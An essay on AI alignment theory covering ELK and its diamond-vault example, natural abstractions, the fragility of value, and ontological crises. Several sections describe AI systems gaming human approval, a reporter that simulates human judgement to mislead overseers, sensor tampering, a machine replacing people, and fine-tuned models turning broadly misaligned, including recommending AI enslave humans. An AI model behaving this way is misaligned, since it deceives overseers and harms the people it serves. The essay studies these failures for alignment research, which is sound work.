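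A rule for translating a predictor's knowledge into human concepts can take a long time to run. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 carbon atoms. If the predictor tracked atoms individually, the rule for finding the diamond might be short (look for carbon atoms in a particular lattice), but applying it would require an enormous search. The rule can also be long. If the predictor kept its knowledge as a list of statements in a private language, the translator might need a dictionary with an entry for every term, even if looking up any one answer were quick.

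ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* requires a solution to work no matter how complex translation is or how much computation it takes. When translation is very complex and slow, a penalty on the reporter's length or running time would favor the human simulator, which needs only the video and a good enough model of how people interpret videos.

The natural latent theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because it doesn't account for how difficult translation is. Translation may be easier in practice. A reporter can reuse the predictor's own computation, so training the two together might take little more compute than training the predictor alone. Translation should also be much shorter for a language model, which already has to connect its internal states to human words.

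### Natural latents in the vault

All of ARC's counterexamples assume that the predictor's concepts differ from people's, possibly very greatly. *Core assumptions of ELK* argues that the problem still presupposes some overlap. ARC lists several signs that together are strong evidence that the predictor knows about the diamond. One is that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond and improves its predictions. If so, tracking the diamond is useful to both the predictor and people.

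Tracking the same thing still doesn't guarantee having the same concept. The post's example is the footballer Lionel Messi, whom you could follow with a GPS device hidden in his jacket or by reading about his matches and personal life online. The two methods would usually give the same location, but they would fail in different circumstances. If he lent someone the jacket, only the GPS method would go wrong.

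To apply the theorem about Alice and Bob, let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras. The human latent is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the machine's latent is whatever the predictor uses to explain why the cameras agree. The theorem requires three things:

- The person and the predictor give the same probabilities to every combination of footage.
- The predictor's latent mediates between the cameras.
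- You can tell from either camera alone whether the diamond is there.

Mediation is plausible if you include enough of the predictor's internal state. When nobody can tamper with the cameras, the third condition, redundancy, holds too. The predictor's latent then determines whether the diamond is there, even if the predictor has no separate variable for diamonds. In principle, someone who could read that latent could tell whether the diamond is there.

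Tampering weakens this guarantee. Suppose the diamond stays put in 90% of cases, a thief takes it in plain view in 9%, and a thief takes it and fakes both pictures perfectly in the other 1%. Before looking, you have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Either camera reduces this to 0.079 bits. The theorem guarantees that the predictor's latent leaves at most the sum of the two redundancy errors, which is 0.16 bits.

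A very crude latent satisfies this condition. If each camera shows either a diamond or an empty pedestal, a latent that records only which of these they show mediates perfectly. It leaves 0.079 bits of uncertainty on average, well within the bound, but doesn't help tell a real diamond from a fake. That uncertainty comes entirely from the cases where the cameras show a diamond, which are the cases people wanted a reporter for.

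Suppose that faked pictures flicker faintly on both cameras. A mediating latent must register the flicker, because it appears on both cameras. Whether the diamond is there also becomes redundant, because careful enough analysis of either camera's footage would reveal the fake. So the theorem can cover facts that people would overlook. But the theorem also requires the person's model to predict the flicker as well as the machine's does, and most people wouldn't know to expect it. In general, a person and a predictor are least likely to agree about plans too complicated for the person to follow.

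You could choose different observables, such as the results of inspections by two jewelers. The predictor would then have to predict the results of inspections, including ones nobody carries out. ARC also considers the possibility of tampering so thorough that no later action would reveal it, in which case no choice of observables would help.

A friend's happiness is harder to translate than a diamond because people can hide grief even when nobody is tampering with the evidence. The friend's voice and letters both leave considerable doubt. The available evidence also doesn't come close to settling many other things people care about, such as whether an apology was sincere or whether a dead parent would have approved of something. The redundancy condition fails in these cases, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation, although one may still exist.

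Wentworth had applied an earlier version of the theory to the vault in February 2022, in *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK*. Suppose the real diamond has a tiny scratch visible in many early frames. If the diamond in the later frames lacks the scratch, the two are separate natural abstractions, and someone who could read the predictor's abstractions could detect the switch. This test would fail if the replacement were a perfect copy.

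Wentworth also pointed out that an efficient predictor may never compute what happens behind the screen, since its task is only to predict the video, and in that case there is no knowledge to elicit. He hoped that people could continue the simulation themselves, using the physics the predictor had learned. The method also mixed the diamond, the wall and the lighting together in a single summary. Condensation has since provided a theory of how to separate such parts, but no practical way to do it in a large network.

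### What experiments have recovered

Language models are a favorable case for testing elicitation because they learn from human writing and researchers can ask them about facts that people already know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually recovered the right answer from the models' internal activity even when the output was wrong. But these models still had to answer correctly when the name was absent, so their training favored keeping the right answers available.

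Ordinary mistakes are different. If models often represented the right answer internally when they gave a wrong one, a detector using their internal activity as well as their outputs should be much better at spotting errors than one using outputs alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) tested this on a Qwen model and a Llama model, using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On multiple-choice questions, adding internal activity raised the score by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, but the detector was already nearly perfect without it.

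*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small benefit. Using a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer was correct improved on the best prediction from the prompt by at most about three percentage points, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests this is because correctness depends on the world, so the model may have no representation of it, whereas the model must represent its own decision to refuse a question.

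*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. It averages the difference between a model's activity for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then uses the resulting direction to choose among candidate answers. This beat choosing the answer with the most probable wording by up to 32 percentage points on factual tests and by 38 to 52 on a test of common misconceptions. The comparison overstates the method's advantage, since a model can assign low probability to an answer's wording and still pick it when asked which answer is right. The direction was also much less impressive at judging single answers, with an AUROC of 0.693 compared with 0.578. The paper has since appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the large gains probably shouldn't carry much weight.

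Armstrong and colleagues also found that the directions for different kinds of question were nearly at right angles in two of the three models they compared, and that a direction learned from factual questions didn't work on misconceptions. If that holds up, people couldn't find one "truth" direction on easy questions and rely on it for hard ones.

Researchers have also trained reporters that answer in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it. Their training includes questions with known answers, such as what text came just before or after. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on models that play a word-guessing game with a secret word can make such an oracle blind to particular concepts. Training a reporter on the kind of secret you want it to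 uncover can therefore make it worse.

The small gains on ordinary mistakes are only weak evidence against elicitation, because elicitation can't recover an answer that the model doesn't contain. These experiments also don't test a severe ontology mismatch, since they all use language models and questions about concepts that people already have.

### Understanding a concept and planning with it

A machine can represent a human concept accurately without using it to choose its own actions. Similarly, an astronomer can learn enough astrology to tell which days an astrologer would call unlucky, and still schedule observations by the weather.

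A textbook planner picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

E[U | a] = Σ P(outcome | a) U(outcome).

Learning more about people improves P, the machine's predictions, but its goal, U, may depend on completely different variables. A machine with an exact model of what people mean by "safe" might use it only to predict when they will complain.

In an extreme case, a machine might model the whole world as quantum fields, with no separate variable for a person or a diamond. It could still pass any test of human concepts by predicting the sounds a person would make in reply to each question. This might seem harmless, because the machine should still be able to follow an instruction such as "run the company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation, with every word meaning what people mean by it", since it could predict how they would classify any outcome.

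This shows that the machine has the necessary knowledge, but the designers still have to make the instruction its goal. If they reward it when people approve, it may learn to pursue signals of approval instead. While people are present, their reactions can correct some of its mistakes. When nobody is there to ask, "what people would accept" refers to a hypothetical person, and the machine fills in the details using its own concepts. Today's language models plainly contain a lot of knowledge about what people mean, so making their goals refer to the right concept looks like a bigger obstacle than teaching them the concept.

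Researchers can partly test whether a system plans with a concept by altering its representation of that concept. If the system's answers about what people think change but its plans don't, it probably models the concept without planning with it. If the astronomer forgot some astrology, for example, the answers about unlucky days would change but the observing schedule would stay the same.

A reliable direct translator would make it less important for the planner to use human concepts, because people could ask it what each plan would do and reject the bad ones. But a planner that searches through enough plans for one that people will approve is likely to find one that the translator gets wrong, so the translator would need to be accurate even about plans selected for their ability to win approval.

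## How the hypothesis changes the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals reliably and in detail. In his view, a planner whose goal refers to slightly the wrong concept is more likely to do enormous harm than slight harm.

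Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind might share every human value except the dislike of repetition, find the best possible experience, and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission is this serious, not that every omission is. He later compared the problem to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like the person you wanted.

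Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is one particular algorithm that evolution happened to produce, so an intelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless. Most machines that maximize something would explore just enough to find a good option and then repeat it. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose lives he couldn't understand, but he considers that wish a human value too, and such a galaxy will come about only if something that wants it works to bring it about.

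The argument that value is fragile rests on three claims: human values have many parts, so a full description of them is long; some errors in that description would lose nearly everything of value; and something will optimize hard enough for those errors to matter. Each claim could be false while the others are true. The natural abstraction hypothesis bears mainly on the first claim and on which errors are likely.

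### Thirty units to divide

Suppose a machine has 30 units of resources to divide among health, freedom and friendship. If it spends a, b and c units on them, people's true utility is

U = log a + log b + log c, with a + b + c = 30.

Natural logarithms have diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20. The best division gives each term 10 units. A machine that puts the wrong weights on the three terms will divide the units in proportion to those weights. The last column of the table converts the loss into the number of units you could throw away and be equally badly off if you divided the rest perfectly.

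| Weights in the machine's goal | Division | Utility lost | Equivalent waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 units |
| 1.1, 1, 0.9 | 11, 10, 9 | 0.01 | 0.1 units |
| 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 15, 10, 5 | 0.29 | 2.7 units |
| 1.9, 1, 0.1 | 19, 10, 1 | 1.66 | 12.8 units |
| 1, 1, 0 | 15, 15, 0 | No limit | All 30 units |

Errors of 10% in two of the weights barely reduce utility, because utility is nearly flat around its maximum. The loss is roughly half the sum of the squared errors, so halving the errors cuts it to a quarter. But leaving friendship out entirely makes utility fall without limit, because the machine then has no reason to spend anything on friendship and c falls to zero.

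The harm from an omission also depends on how hard the machine optimizes. If it starts from the ideal division and can move only one unit away from friendship, utility falls by 0.008, less than the 10% errors cause under strong optimization. If it can move five units, utility falls by 0.25.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves a general version of this. It considers a machine whose goal lists only some of the things a person values, all of which compete for the same resources, and gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete list indefinitely makes overall utility arbitrarily low. It also shows that people do better if the machine must take account of what its goal leaves out, or if they can revise the goal as it works. In the example, someone who checked after the first unit had moved would see friendship falling and could add it to the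 list.

The logarithm matters too, because it makes the absence of any one thing infinitely bad. If utility were √a + √b + √c, leaving out friendship would reduce the maximum by only 18%. So Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that people value some things that nothing else can replace. Conscious experience seems a good candidate, since it's hard to see what would compensate for a universe without any.

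The forum post *On the fragility of values* makes the same distinction with a utility function equal to the lowest of a hundred components, such as love and autonomy. If you leave out autonomy, the machine does nothing to raise it above zero, and the result is terrible. Now suppose you include all hundred but accidentally add an error term W that always lies between 0 and 1. Let x be the best outcome by the true utility U, and y the outcome the machine picks. Because the machine maximizes U + W, U(y) + W(y) is at least U(x) + W(x). The true loss, U(x) − U(y), is therefore at most W(y) − W(x), which can't exceed 1. The loss stays small however hard the machine optimizes, provided the error is small for every possible outcome.

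### A concept that works until it doesn't

That condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose people want real friends, but the machine's concept of friendship covers anything that feels like time with a friend. A unit of resources produces one unit of this feeling when spent on real friendship and k units when spent on artificial companions.

While k is below 1, the machine gives no resources to artificial companions. It divides them 10, 10, 10, as people would want, so its behavior gives no sign of a mistake. If a better product raises k to 1.01, the machine moves all ten of its friendship units to artificial companions. Real friendship falls to zero, even though the goal leaves nothing out and its weights are correct.

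Ordinary training is worst at correcting this error, because a concept that matches the intended one in every familiar situation gets every training example right. For example, the reporter that simulates a human observer gives correct answers when nobody tampers with the cameras watching the diamond. A strong optimizer is also likely to find the unfamiliar situations, because optimizing for the mistaken concept steers it toward them.

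### Missing noses

Yudkowsky's examples all remove some part of human value entirely. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that this shows little about smaller errors, which seem more relevant to a system trained on plenty of human data. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but trained image generators almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom.

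Grace also couldn't think of a utility function that was close enough to human values to survive a lot of training but would still be disastrous. She asked whether it would be one with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy. The table supports her doubt if the errors are in the weights. The artificial companions may be a counterexample, because the machine's concept could survive any amount of training in a world where k was below 1.

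The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, while a strong optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. When researchers adjust a picture to activate part of an image network as much as possible, without further constraints, they tend to get noise and strange high-frequency patterns instead of a better example of what that part detects. A network can therefore model faces very well and still be a poor guide to the most face-like picture possible.

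In reply to an earlier version of Grace's argument, Wentworth said that nobody had defined "close." Two sets of values that seem close to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation, and vice versa. In the allocation example, the weights that leave out friendship (1, 1, 0) are closer to the true weights by ordinary distance than 1.9, 1 and 0.1 are (1 versus 1.27). Yet leaving out friendship loses infinitely more value. The distance between the logarithms of the weights is a better guide to the harm, because it puts the omission infinitely far from the truth.

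We can't say whether small errors in a machine's values are disastrous without specifying how to measure distance between values and what kind of optimizer is involved. The hypothesis would help if it implied that machines represent similarity between values much as we do. The evidence from separately trained networks is only partly encouraging, because their representations match better on which things are neighbors than on exact distances.

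### How much optimization to expect

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the fragility argument for machines that pursue long-term outcomes extremely hard. He grants that if such a machine's values aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people, and he thinks current training methods probably won't get them exactly right. But he argues that nobody should be trying to build such a machine, and that the aim should instead be a system that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power.

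Such refusals depend more on what an action is than on how good its distant results would be. A system that won't lie checks whether a statement is a lie, without trying to minimize the number of lies in the universe. Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error. He imagines a system motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behavior in training but differs from honesty in other cases. This is a problem only if the two concepts differ in a situation the system faces, and if what it then does is catastrophic. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful outside its training data even though it misclassifies carefully designed pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

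The difficulty is that people will also want systems that pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years. A system that pursues a goal hard but won't lie has a reason to look for useful actions that fall just outside its concept of lying. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and says that unfamiliar motives would make a system's behavior harder to predict. He thinks relying on such motives in machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, though less hopeless than Yudkowsky thinks.

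His argument reduces how much the fragility of value matters without refuting it. It also changes which concepts must be natural for the hypothesis to help. A machine that ran the future alone would need the whole of human value, while a safe assistant might need only a few concepts such as "lie", "permission" and "shut down". It's more plausible that these few are natural, though nobody has shown that they are.

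### Fewer ways to miss

If the things people value are natural abstractions, a description of them can be short. If a machine's world model contains a million concepts, specifying one takes about 20 bits, because 2^20 is about a million. Specifying a hundred things that people care about takes about 2,000 bits, and a rough weight for each might add another 400 in total. That comes to 300 bytes, or a few sentences of text. The values are still complex, but the world model already contains most of that complexity.

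Near misses should also be rarer. If natural concepts are roughly discrete, most variants of "friend" aren't in the world model. A machine that learned "friend" from examples would be unlikely to learn "friend, except on Tuesdays". It would also be less likely to leave out part of the concept, because it would learn the parts together.

The hypothesis helps least when concepts close to the intended one are also natural. "Seems like a friend", "makes people feel less lonely" and "wins people's approval" are all useful for predicting what people do, so a good world model should contain them alongside "friend". If one of them differs from the intended concept in one ordinary case in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that a thousand random examples will include no case that separates the two.

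If the hypothesis is true, arbitrary errors are less likely. A system could still learn a natural proxy instead of the intended value, and this might even become more likely because the proxy would be easy to learn. The hypothesis also doesn't prevent errors in how values are weighted, since how much someone cares about freedom relative to health is a fact about that person, but these errors do the least harm.

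### Alignment by default

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* makes the optimistic case. Trees are complicated products of evolution, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction, and Wentworth thinks "human" is one for the same reason. He expects that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, so a system that learns the concept of a human should learn about human values as part of that concept. On this basis, he gave a 70% chance that many systems trained for prediction would have a simple representation of human values.

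To make the system pursue human values, developers would then train it further on feedback about what people want. The feedback would be an imperfect proxy for those values, but the system would already have a simple representation of the values themselves, and using it would be an easy way to score well. Wentworth describes this as the system using human values as a proxy for our proxy.

This step works only if the feedback has the right quality. If it's too poor, the system will learn something unrelated to human values. If it's too detailed, the system can score better by modeling how people produce the feedback, including their mistakes. Wentworth warns that there may be no workable level of quality between the two. He gave this step a 10–20% chance of success even if the system did represent human values simply. He put the whole path's chance of success at about 10% in the short term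 and perhaps half that in the long term.

Wentworth expected the main failure to come from developers trying different methods and keeping whatever seemed to work, which would favor systems that looked aligned over systems that were. A commenter added that a predictor would also learn concepts of what various groups of people say about values. Because feedback consists largely of what people say, one of those concepts would probably fit it better than the concept of the values themselves. Wentworth largely agreed, and gave this as his reason for expecting the path to fail even if the hypothesis is true.

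If the path did work, though, he thought the result would be unusually good, because the system would be pursuing a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successors without amplifying an error at each step. A system that had learned to look good would design a successor that was better at looking good.

In a later discussion, Wentworth said the 70% was his probability that the hypothesis holds and that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He had raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure whether human values themselves are natural, mainly because values can differ so widely between cultures. In the 2020 post, however, he gave the figure for a representation of values themselves, so the revision narrows the claim as well as raising the number.

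The narrower claim is still useful. Two cultures may share the concept of liberty but disagree about how much security to give up for it. If values were just weights on natural inputs like liberty and security, a machine could get the inputs from its world model and the weights from people, and modest mistakes in the weights would do little harm. But values also include relations between their inputs. Most people want their happiness to depend on things that are really happening, and Yudkowsky's self-deceiving mind lacks that relation. A machine could have perfect concepts of happiness, friendship and discovery and still get that relation wrong.

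### Are values like trees?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. His best guess in 2024 was that Yudkowsky basically rejects it and expects advanced machines to think in concepts alien to people, at least where it matters. Wentworth gave this view a 10–20% chance of being basically right, and thought a 99% chance of doom was entirely reasonable if it is.

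He reasons that if a faithful translation of a human concept is extremely long in a machine's internal language, building that concept into the machine's goals would take extreme precision. A machine told to keep people around would keep whatever matched its own concept of people, and might replace us with something that used fewer resources. Asking it to do what its designers meant wouldn't solve the problem, because it couldn't reliably represent their meaning either. If the hypothesis is basically true, most human concepts have fairly short translations, and all these approaches become possible.

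Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the answer depends on the kind of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find electrons in a machine's world model. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on "reflective" concepts such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. A machine might have no general notion of effort and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too. Wentworth gives pain, delight and the wish to control your own future as examples. By contrast, a robot's goal of minimizing the amount of blue in the universe refers to the robot only if the robot is blue.

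This objection is narrower than the claim that all abstractions depend on the observer, and harder to answer. Any observer can find evidence for the concept "tree" in a forest, but not for what people find delightful.

The best reply in the discussion is that people are part of the world too. Anyone predicting elections, markets or conversations has to predict people, and representing what people are trying to get is an efficient way to do that. A predictor might even need to represent values that people haven't worked out yet. Predicting the mistakes students will make on a math problem is easier if you know the right answer. Similarly, when someone is struggling to say what they would value after more thought, a model can better predict what they will say if it represents the values they would reach.

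I expect this reply to work for the broad outlines of human values and to weaken as the details become less useful for prediction.

Someone who knows a neighbor's job, habits and family can predict the neighbor's week quite accurately without knowing what the neighbor would find unbearable about immortality, but a powerful optimizer might make that kind of detail matter.

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably aim a system at a chosen target, even when the system represents that target well. He guessed that this separate concern was the larger disagreement. Wentworth shares the doubt and places his hopes in methods such as retargeting a system's search directly.

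### Many moralities may be equally natural

Even a machine that represents human values perfectly has to represent many versions of them, and these can differ widely. For example, one short and fairly natural moral theory favors the greatest total welfare, and another favors the greatest average welfare. They always agree when the number of people is fixed, but they disagree about whether 10 billion people with a welfare of 8 each are better than a trillion barely happy people with a welfare of 0.1 each. The larger population has a higher total, 100 billion compared with 80 billion, but a lower average. A machine could not learn which theory its designers held from any ordinary choice about how to treat existing people.

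People may not have settled such questions themselves. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single correct way to extend moral practices to a new case. People might still care about extending them in their own way, even if they don't clearly know what that way is. If so, a machine couldn't find the answer by studying the world apart from people. It would have to learn how people reason about unfamiliar cases, and their answers might vary from person to person or from day to day.

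Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same variety. If people would still disagree after ideal reflection, human values occupy a region instead of a single point. Letting a machine with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide it. This weakens the case that a machine's values must be exactly right. The argument is less reassuring if you think another person's values, optimized to the limit, would also produce a future you found nearly worthless. Training also has to be able to produce values inside the region, and a system that fits ordinary human judgments could still fall outside it in extraordinary cases.

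### What language models have settled

Language models offer some evidence on these questions. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* that they had already made part of the problem look easier than expected. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had long stressed how hard it is to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you ask a wish-granting device to get your mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing up the building. By 2023 GPT-4 could recognize that this wasn't what you meant, and could judge many everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett argued that developers could use this judgment to evaluate outcomes instead of writing down human values by hand.

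Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected an advanced machine to understand what people want. The difficulty, they said, was getting that understanding into the machine's preferences, a problem alignment researchers often summarize as "the genie knows but doesn't care". Critics also doubted that GPT-4's judgments would remain reliable if a much more capable system searched for outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly.

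Barnett anticipated part of this reply by saying he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about people. He seems right on the narrower question of specification. A developer who uses a language model's judgment is unlikely to leave out boredom or friendship, so omissions like those in Yudkowsky's original examples are now much easier to avoid. But GPT-4's performance on ordinary cases is little evidence of whether its concepts would separate real friends from artificial ones once k passed 1.

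Carlsmith adds a reason to think that knowing a concept and caring about it may be connected. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Evolution couldn't aim human motives at genetic fitness, because people had no concept of it until recently. Having the right concept early makes it more likely, though not certain, that training will use it. Carlsmith also argues that people who count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behavior there as evidence that it's easier.

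### Insecure code and a change of character

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The training data contained nothing about politics, philosophy or harming people. Yet the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions. The original model practically never did.

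In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the training didn't make the model broadly misaligned. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on what writing the code implied about the assistant.

Later work found a fairly simple internal cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that changed during such training. One, a "toxic persona" feature, strongly affected whether a model gave misaligned answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) took a direction from one misaligned model and used it to suppress misalignment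 in models trained on different harmful data.

Some of the same researchers then tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned in general. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reports that this required an extra penalty for changing the model's behavior on other topics. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fit the data with a smaller change to the model and was more stable when the researchers disturbed the weights.

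An optimist can read this as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Training on insecure code changed behavior that had nothing to do with code, which would be surprising if good conduct were a set of unrelated habits. The model seems to have something like a general concept of good or bad character, and training acted on that concept more easily than it taught the narrow rule shown in the examples. The quick recovery suggests that good examples sometimes generalize as broadly as bad ones.

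A pessimist can point out that nobody intended the change, and that 6,000 code examples were enough to cause it. The model presumably retained its knowledge of what people value but stopped acting on it, as "the genie knows but doesn't care" would predict. If developers can change a model's character this much by accident, they don't have precise control over what their training teaches.

These readings are compatible, because if training can easily find a concept, it can also find it by accident. The experiments are good evidence that language models have a simple representation of the difference between broadly decent and broadly villainous conduct. They are much weaker evidence that this distinction reflects the structure of the world, since the models learned from human writing, which is full of heroes and villains. They also provide little evidence about finer distinctions. A direction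 that separates a helpful assistant from a malicious one may not separate an assistant that cares about people's welfare from one that cares about their approval.

Researchers could test that by training a model on narrow examples of good conduct in which welfare and approval always agree, such as giving sound medical advice to grateful patients. They would then test the model on unrelated tasks where the two conflict, such as telling a novelist that a beloved manuscript doesn't work. If models with different designs consistently favored welfare, that would suggest models tend to learn the intended concept. If they split, or favored approval, the natural near miss would be a practical problem for even the simplest values.

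## When concepts change, and when they are fixed too early

A machine that learns exactly the concept its designers intended can still lose it in an ontological crisis, when its world model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell whether it is succeeding.

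Designers could avoid the problem by giving the machine a goal about its own sensor readings, which stay available whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this because the machine could succeed by interfering with its sensors, as the thief does with the screen in ARC's vault example. He looks instead for a way to translate the goal.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

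The method looks for a map, φ, that gives the probability that each square in the new model corresponds to each square in the old one. A second map goes in the opposite direction. The value of a new square s is the average value of the old squares r that it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r|s) U_old(r).

You can judge a pair of maps by translating a state from one model into the other, predicting the next state there, translating the result back, and comparing it with the first model's own prediction. Suppose the agent steps right from the fourth of the five squares. The new model predicts square 5. Going through the old model gives the same result, because new square 4 maps to old square 3, a step right leads to old square 4, and old square 4 maps back to new square 5. The match is worse from new square 3, where the new model predicts with certainty that a step right leads to square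 4, but going through the old model gives only a 36% chance of that.

De Blanc adds up these mismatches, measured as KL divergences, for every square and both actions. He does the same for what the agent would see, then repeats the calculation in the other direction. A computer searches for the maps with the smallest total. The table shows the best map found, rounded, and the result of applying it to two goals.

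| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 3 | 4 |
| Value if only the right end counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if each old square is worth its number | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc also mentions an answer he finds less plausible, that the agent could stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same square, so the original goal didn't distinguish them. The method gives the right end as the answer because the agent can see it. If the designers had cared about a charging point three steps from the left end, that answer would have been wrong.

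De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. The search also got stuck on several different solutions, and the map in the table was the best of ten runs.

### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The machine's model represents each atom as an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The machine's goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain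 exactly four other type-6 objects.

Experiments then show that atoms have parts. A sensible machine would conclude that carbon atoms are those with six protons in the nucleus and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it.

Without that step, the machine may act as if it were in a simulation and try to make diamonds in the world outside. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation for the experiments is that an enormous computer, itself made of such atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the machine's camera shows. The machine would act the same way if it could consider other universes but its goal gave them all the same score. Even if it were 99.9% sure that carbon has parts, it would choose its plan based on the remaining 0.1%, because every plan would score zero if carbon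 did have parts.

Rebinding also raises questions that the original goal doesn't answer. One is whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it behaves chemically like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once you describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, you find animals that have some of these and lack others, and the facts about brains don't determine how much you should care about those animals.

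Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, objected in the comments that the problem comes from writing the goal directly in the machine's built-in concepts, an approach that looks unpromising anyway. If the machine had learned from experience what a word meant, it could use the same process to work out what the word meant under the new physics. This objection is stronger now that language models learn words from how people use them. But a learned definition can change, and people need some assurance that it will change in the right way. They may need it soon, because according to Arbital, a machine will probably find more efficient ways of representing familiar things long before it discovers new physics.

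### Following the new model or keeping the old concepts

A goal that follows the world model can drift as the model is revised. In the corridor, if you translate old square 2 into the new model and back, the probability of getting square 2 again is 85%. After ten round trips, it is 47%. The right end always translates back to itself, because the agent can see when it is there. A goal may therefore survive many revisions if it refers to something the agent can clearly recognize, but otherwise it can shift slightly with each revision without any single shift looking like a mistake.

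A goal tied to its original concepts doesn't drift, but it keeps whatever was wrong with them. Suppose the designers believed that the mind was a soul independent of the body, and told a machine to protect minds in this sense. The machine would have no reason to prevent brain damage, because a brain injury couldn't harm a mind defined that way. It could learn all of neuroscience, use it to predict what people do, and still ignore it when choosing what to protect.

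Ontological lock-in is this second kind of failure, in which concepts stay fixed despite good reason to revise them. It differs from the lock-in of values, which would mean that nobody could change the weights a machine uses to divide 30 units among health, freedom and friendship. If the machine's concepts were locked in, nobody could add to that list, or nobody could correct a mistaken definition of friendship. People might then debate the weights freely and still never get real friendship. Ontological lock-in also differs from the lock-in of institutions, because people living under a constitution that nobody can amend may still find new ways to think about it.

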